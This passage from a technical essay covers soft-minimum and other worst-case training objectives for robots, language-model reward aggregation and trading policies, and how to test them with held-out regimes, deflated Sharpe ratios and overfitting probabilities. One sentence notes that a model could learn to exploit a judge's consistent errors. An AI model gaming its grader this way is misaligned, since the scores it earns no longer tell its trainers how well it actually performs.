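Osogami's printed formula multiplies the divergence by 1/τ, the risk aversion, instead of by τ. That would restrict the adversary more as the policy became more cautious, which contradicts the paper's own definition of entropic risk. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, by Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, gives a step-by-step solution for discounted costs by letting the value function depend on time.

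Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping on a step, and a slip costs 10 points. At temperature τ = 5, minimising entropic risk is like planning for a 7% chance of slipping. At τ = 2, the chance becomes 60%. If the robot never slips in the simulator, the chance stays at zero at any temperature.

Entropic risk over episodes protects less well against lasting errors in the physics, because the adversary incurs the penalty at every step. Doubling a 1% chance of slipping adds about 0.004 nats to the penalty per step, or 3.9 nats over 1,000 steps. If one of ten training environments has the slippery floor, a soft-minimum's adversary can put all its weight on that environment with a penalty of 2.3 nats, regardless of episode length. A soft-minimum over environments is therefore better suited to lasting errors, such as a robot that may always be heavier than expected, and entropic risk over episodes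 to brief disturbances, such as gusts of wind.

### Several criteria for one answer

Trainers often score a language model's answers on several criteria and average the results, so a clear style can make up for missing medical information. *RVPO* (Reward-Variance Policy Optimization; Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) replaced the average with a soft-minimum. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each medical question, and another model judged which of 5 to 17 criteria each answer met. For each criterion, the program standardized the 16 scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. It then took the soft-minimum of each answer's standardized scores, lowering τ from 2 to 0.5 during training.

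Each criterion thus corresponds to a window, but the soft-minimum applies to individual answers rather than to the model's average performance on each criterion.

Montero and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, running each method five times. They tested the models every 50 steps on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health questions. The table gives the average score at each run's best checkpoint and at the end of training.

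| Method | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of criteria | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Soft-minimum | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Judge gives one overall grade | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |

The soft-minimum mainly helped by limiting a collapse late in training. At the end of training, it led the average by two to six standard errors at every model size. At the best checkpoint, that lead was almost zero for the smallest model and about three standard errors for the largest. At 14B, its leads over the minimum and the single overall grade were small enough that they could be due to chance.

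In single runs at 7B, the soft-minimum improved accuracy, completeness and awareness of context, but lowered communication quality and instruction following. In a separate experiment on calling software tools, the model learned the required format sooner with the soft-minimum, but its final accuracy was about the same.

The soft-minimum does not necessarily concentrate on the criteria that the model finds hardest. Suppose only one of the 16 answers meets a hard criterion, and only one fails an easy criterion. After rescaling, the rare success scores about +3.9 and the rare failure −3.9. If each of these answers also scores zero on one other criterion, the combined scores are:

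| Method | Rare success | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +1.9 | −1.9 |
| Soft-minimum, τ = 2 | +1.1 | −2.8 |
| Soft-minimum, τ = 0.5 | +0.35 | −3.5 |

At the lower temperature, training discourages the rare failure ten times as strongly as it encourages the rare success. Montero and colleagues' measurements fit this calculation. In the 3B model, the weakest criterion received 1.01 times an equal share of the weight under the soft-minimum and 0.92 times under the minimum. The method may therefore help mainly by keeping the model from losing abilities it already has, which would explain why the gains are largest at the end of training. Starting at τ = 2 preserves more of the signal from rare successes, much as CeSoR's gradual schedule does.

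The choice of temperature schedule rests on weak evidence. Montero and colleagues chose it from single runs of the 7B model, scored on HealthBench itself. The chosen schedule had a final score of 0.204 in that comparison but averaged 0.152 over the five later runs. A schedule that started at τ = 1 instead of 2 had a final score of zero.

A simpler change may work as well. Each criterion had an importance weight, but the program applied the weights before rescaling, which cancels them. Applying them after rescaling and taking an ordinary average gave a final score of 0.213 in a single 7B run.

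Another experiment simulated an unreliable judge by replacing its verdict on one criterion with a coin toss. The soft-minimum gave that criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 2.10 for the minimum, and HealthBench scores barely changed. These errors were random, though, and consistent ones could do more damage because a model could learn to exploit them.

### Groups of people and groups of problems

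Group-robust preference optimisation trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The windows are groups of people, and training gives more weight to the groups whose choices the model predicts worst. This can help a minority whose preferences are consistent but differ from the majority's. It can go wrong when the members of a group disagree with each other. If their choices are effectively random, the usual loss can't fall below ln 2 (about 0.69), so the group attracts weight that can't improve the result, like a market window in which no policy can do well. Using regret instead of loss would require an estimate of how predictable each group is.

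*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies Group DRO to reasoning, where the natural windows are groups of problems. Here, too, extra weight may have no effect. A common training method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If every attempt fails, the differences are all zero, and a larger weight doesn't change them. For very hard problems, more attempts are therefore more useful than more weight. With a 1% success rate, 16 attempts include at least one success 15% of the time, while 100 attempts do so 63% of the time.

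### Room for improvement and enough data

Worst-case training worked best in these studies when a better policy existed for the weak cases and the trainer could collect enough data to find it. A heavy robot can still walk if it moves differently. With RoML, a simulated humanoid learned to lean forward so that gravity helped pull it along. Putting more emphasis on heavy robots in the training objective can therefore lead to a better policy, unlike putting more emphasis on a group of people whose choices are random.

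The most extreme settings often did worse than milder ones, even in the cases they were meant to protect. In EPOpt, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.05 left 12 episodes per update instead of 24, and the 10th-percentile return fell from 2,848 to 2,633. In PG-BROIL's short-cut test, training only on CVaR gave a worse average and a worse tail than keeping 20% of the weight on the average. CVaR-ML failed on the cheetah tasks, while RoML succeeded by collecting more data from the hard ones.

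## Testing whether a worst-case objective has worked

A policy trained on a soft-minimum will usually do better in its worst training windows than one trained on an average, because it was trained to. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how the policy will perform on new data. Showing that it is robust to regimes requires testing it on periods not used in training and comparing it with simpler policies on the same periods.

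### Regimes that have never occurred

Even perfect training can't protect a policy from a regime that is missing from the history. Suppose a trader divides money between cash, which returns 2% a year, and an equal mix of shares and government bonds. In the four regimes on record, bonds tended to rise when shares fell. In a fifth regime, which has not happened yet, both fall together.

| | Regime 1 | Regime 2 | Regime 3 | Regime 4 | New regime |
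|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in shares and bonds | 9% | 6% | 5% | 3% | −15% |
| Half in cash | 5.5% | 4% | 3.5% | 2.5% | −6.5% |
| All in cash | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In all four past regimes, the return rises with the amount in shares and bonds. Investing everything therefore gives the highest possible soft-minimum at any temperature, and no weighting of the four regimes can bring the weighted mean return below 3%. In the new regime, the same policy loses 15%. A larger KL budget would not help, because the KL divergence is infinite when the future includes a regime that has zero probability in the history.

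The trainer can cover conditions missing from the historical data by adding an invented regime. If this regime has a 15% loss and the same starting weight as the others, the best policy holds only cash at every temperature. If the loss is 10%, the best policy keeps some money in shares and bonds at every temperature, so the result depends on a guess about an event that nobody has seen.

Simulators can produce many such windows. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues test AI trading agents in simulated cryptocurrency markets with four progressive forms of manipulation. These tests cover only dangers the designers thought of. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) creates artificial price histories with a generative adversarial network, a neural network trained to imitate real data. But a network trained on the four past regimes has no examples of the fifth.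 In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) note that a model for generating prices can itself overfit or leave out features that matter.

Another way is to let the adversary alter the windows, within a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. The market-making study by Chen and colleagues used such a limit.

In the example, we can measure the distance between two regimes as the average change in share and bond returns, in percentage points. An adversary with a limit of r points can lower the fully invested policy's mean return from 5.75% to (5.75 − r)%, while cash still returns 2%. Training against this adversary therefore favours cash once r exceeds 3.75. A future that spends a fifth of its time in the new regime, and otherwise resembles the past, is at least 4.15 points away. Nothing in the four past regimes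 justifies choosing a limit of 4.15 over 2, and a different definition of distance would make different futures count as close.

### Holding out whole regimes

The tester first has to decide which data to keep out of training. Random days are a bad choice because neighbouring days have a lot in common. For example, in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) asked AI agents to build models that rank futures contracts by their volatility-adjusted returns over 20 trading days. The outcomes for two consecutive days share 19 of their 20 daily returns, so a model trained on one day has been trained on most of the outcome for the next.

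Each agent reported a validation score, the rank correlation between its predictions and the outcomes. The researchers then scored the model on four later years, where a typical result was about 0.11. Of the 28 runs that validated on random days, 26 reported a score more than 0.2 too high, an error nearly twice the typical result. Among the 115 runs that kept the days in order, the median run reported a score 0.009 too low. When the prompt required a gap between training and validation days, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.049.

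EconoTimes reported these figures in December 2026 as a comparison of validation methods. In the original study, most of the agents chose their own method, and some models chose badly more often than others. On seven of the ten prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used random days in 18 of 35 runs and Claude Fable 5.1 never did. Differences between the models may therefore explain part of the gap, although the overlap between outcomes convincingly explains most of it.

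Even when the days are kept in order, a validation period that covers only one regime can favour the wrong policies. Bencsik and colleagues also gave the agents a practice year that happened to run against the rest of the history. About 96% of the models scored below zero on that year, yet 98% scored above zero in all four later years. In a related experiment with 361 models, practice scores correlated with later scores at −0.62. Eight agents reversed some of their predictions to suit the practice year and bet virtual money on them, and 24 of those 25 bets lost. These results all come from a single market history.

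A better design leaves out one regime, trains on the others, and repeats this until every regime has served as the test. The tester should also drop the days on either side of the held-out regime, for at least the length of the policy's window of past prices. This design sometimes trains on later data and tests on earlier data, which is acceptable for comparing two objectives, but an estimate of future profit should come from training only on the past.

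How much of a regime the tester holds out also matters. If the history contains three crashes, holding out one tests whether the policy copes when a familiar kind of regime returns, which is what a soft-minimum is supposed to achieve. Holding out all three crashes tests the much stronger claim that the policy copes with an unfamiliar kind of regime.

The held-out periods must be long enough to measure performance reliably. *The Time Value of Evolution* (2026) uses a careful design of ten rounds, each with four months of training, one month of validation, a three-day gap and one sealed month of testing. But a Sharpe ratio from one month has a standard error of about 3.5, and pooling all ten test months only reduces it to 1.1.

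Finally, the tester should choose the score in advance and look at the held-out data only once. In QuantPedia's comparison of regime models, short training histories scored better on statistical fit, while the longest one scored better on regime stability and trading-strategy results. A researcher who chose the score afterwards could have supported either conclusion. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) guards against this with a plan that its researchers fixed before they looked at the test period.

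### Controls

A soft-minimum policy may do well on held-out regimes for reasons other than the adversary. Each of the following controls rules out one of those reasons.

| Control | Likely conclusion if it does equally well |
|---|---|
| Pooled score only | The soft-minimum adds nothing |
| Plain mean of the window scores | The benefit comes from scoring windows separately |
| Mean minus a variance penalty | Making the scores more even is enough |
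| Pooled training, with positions scaled to keep volatility steady | The benefit comes from taking less risk in turbulent periods |
| Pooled training with earlier stopping | The benefit comes from less overfitting |

The DeePM study did not include the plain mean as a control. All the controls need as much tuning as the soft-minimum, since an untuned control is easy to beat. The tester should also rescale every test record to the same volatility, because a policy can roughly halve its largest drawdown just by halving its positions.

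The comparison should also include a simple trading rule. Pollok and Robik's better network had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 across all their futures, against 0.52 for holding equal amounts of each. When they resampled the returns, the network did better only 59% of the time. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of AI trading agents, reports that comparison with a concrete baseline eliminated three of the project's apparent discoveries, all of which repackaged information that was already visible.

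### The worst held-out windows

An average score can hide poor results in the worst periods, which a worst-case objective is meant to improve. Portfolio Optimizer's *The Sharpe Stability Ratio* makes the related point that a single Sharpe ratio can't distinguish persistent skill from occasional success. The tester should therefore publish the score of every held-out window and the average of the worst tenth.

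The worst tenth of quarters will look bad even for a good policy. If a policy has a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 in every quarter, the worst tenth of its measured quarterly scores will average about −2.5, because each score has a standard error of 2. This average is hard to interpret without the same figure for a control.

Comparing the two policies in the quarters where the control did worst is biased toward the new policy. Some of those quarters were bad because the control was unlucky, and the new policy will not have shared all of its bad luck. Suppose both policies have a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 throughout and their luck has a correlation of 0.8. In the control's worst tenth of quarters, the control will average −2.5 and the new policy −1.8, so the new policy will appear better by 0.7 even though the two are equally good. Comparing each policy's own worst tenth avoids this bias, as does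 choosing the quarters by something unrelated to either policy's luck, such as regime labels set in advance.

### Seeds and years

A neural network's result depends on its random starting parameters, so the tester should train every version several times, using the same set of random seeds for each. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise from training but not the noise from the limited test history. Suppose results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 16 years of test data give a standard error of 0.25. The total standard error is then 0.27 with one seed and still 0.25 with a hundred.

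Counting more trades doesn't solve the problem either. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* found that treating positions as independent made its error margins about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day share market moves. Similarly, 50 contracts over 64 quarters give fewer than 3,200 independent windows.

Few years of market data are available for a test like this. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, calculates that it takes about eleven years of new data to distinguish a strategy's true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from zero. Comparing two good policies takes longer. If their true Sharpe ratios differ by 0.25, as with DeePM with and without the soft-minimum, and their returns have a correlation of 0.8, then 25 years of data give a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, and about 50 years give an 80% chance.

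*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists ignoring the chance of missing a real effect as one of five common errors. If a ten-year test finds no significant benefit from the soft-minimum, that does not show the objective failed, because the test may have been too short to detect the benefit.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Another of the five errors is to ignore how many strategies someone tried. Testing four temperatures, three window lengths and three values of λ takes 36 training runs, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. Bailey and López de Prado (2014) proposed a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. It compares the best result with the highest Sharpe ratio that chance would be expected to produce among strategies with no skill:

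threshold = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

N is the number of independent trials, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The expression in square brackets approximates the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For roughly normal daily returns,

deflated Sharpe ratio ≈ Φ[(best Sharpe ratio − threshold) × √years]

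The result is a number between 0 and 1, and researchers usually require at least 0.95. The full formula also adjusts for skewness and fat tails.

Gencay had a language model propose a hundred strategies for trading US shares and tested the 99 valid ones on data from 2017 to 2021. With a few other entries, the record of the search came to 102 trials, and the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69. The calculation goes as follows:

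1. For N = 102, the expression in brackets is 2.54.
2. The trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.477 (worked back from the published threshold), so the threshold is 2.54 × 0.477 = 1.21.
3. The best strategy beat the threshold by 0.48. Multiplying by √5, for five years of data, gives 1.07.
4. Φ(1.07) is 0.86, which falls short of 0.95.

From 2022 to 2025, which played no part in the search, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, while simply holding the shares earned 0.60.

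The correction depends on an honest count of trials. If Gencay had reported only ten trials with the same spread, the threshold would have been 0.75 and the deflated ratio 0.98, a clear pass. For a trained policy, the count should include every finished training run whose results influenced the choice, even if it was later abandoned, but not individual gradient steps. If runs at neighbouring temperatures produce almost the same policy, there are fewer independent trials than runs.

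The deflated ratio corrects only for selection. Gencay also tested a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 during the search, 51.5 on the held-out years and a deflated ratio of 1.00, so neither the correction nor the held-out data revealed the leak. The deflated ratio also applies to the Sharpe ratio of the whole record, so a policy can pass and still fail badly in one regime.

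### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues' method can use any score, including the soft-minimum or the average of the worst tenth of windows, so it suits a worst-case objective better. It estimates how often the policy that looks best on some of the data turns out to be worse than most of the alternatives on the rest:

1. Record the returns of every candidate policy over the same days.
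2. Cut the record into 16 consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. Pick eight blocks and find the candidate with the best score on them.
4. Rank that candidate against the others on the remaining eight blocks.
5. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of picking eight blocks out of 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen candidate ranks below the median.

The researchers tried the method on a trading rule with 8,800 possible settings and about four years of purely random prices. The best setting had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, but the probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, while the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. The method separated the two cases far better than the Sharpe ratio did, although both would have failed the customary 5% limit.

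When the candidates are neural networks, the recorded returns should come from periods that each network did not train on. A network trained on the whole record can look good in both halves because it has memorised them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) retrains the policy for each split of the data and uses only the returns from the validation sets.

The probability can be high even when the policies are good. If five temperatures work equally well, the best one on any eight blocks is best by luck, and it will often rank below the median on the others. In that case, the choice of temperature doesn't matter much. A low probability can also mislead. It was only 0.01 for Gencay's search, where most candidates lost money, because the winner kept its rank among them.

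*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) objects that the test halves are highly correlated. Two test halves share four of their eight blocks on average, so the 12,870 splits provide much less evidence than the same number of independent splits would. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues themselves warn that the method cannot detect that a strategy depends on a regime if the whole record comes from that regime. They also warn against choosing a strategy by its probability of overfitting, since the search would then overfit to that measure.

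### Warning signs

Some problems become visible during training, before anyone opens the held-out data.

If one window holds most of the adversarial weight for hundreds of steps, so that the effective number of windows stays near one, training is making little progress there. Perhaps no policy could do well in that window, or its prices contain an error, or the temperature is too low for such noisy scores. Checking the prices takes little work, so it should come first. The trainer can then retrain without the window and compare the results on validation data. If they stay the same or improve, the weight on that window was probably wasted.

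If the training minimum rises while the validation minimum stays flat, this suggests that the network is memorising its bad windows. Earlier stopping or a stronger penalty on large parameters may help. Changes in the two minimums are more useful to compare than their levels, because a minimum taken over more windows tends to be lower. For a policy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 throughout, the lowest of 64 quarterly scores averages −3.7 and the lowest of eight averages −1.8.

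Falling activity, such as longer holding periods, can mean that the policy has learned to avoid bad scores by doing very little. This is most likely when the trainer scores windows by return or drawdown. Trading less can also be a reasonable response to trading costs, so retraining with lower costs is a useful check. If the policy still hardly trades, costs are probably not the reason.

The last check is to move the window boundaries. With 63-day windows, the trainer can start the first window 21 days later, then 42 days later, and retrain each time. If the soft-minimum policy beats the control with one set of boundaries and loses with another, its advantage probably depends on how the boundaries divide a few events, or is too small to distinguish from noise. The trainer should report all three results, not just the best. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* bases this rule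 on a failed claim, in which only one of 35 overlapping definitions of an effect gave a result clearly above zero, about as many as chance would produce.
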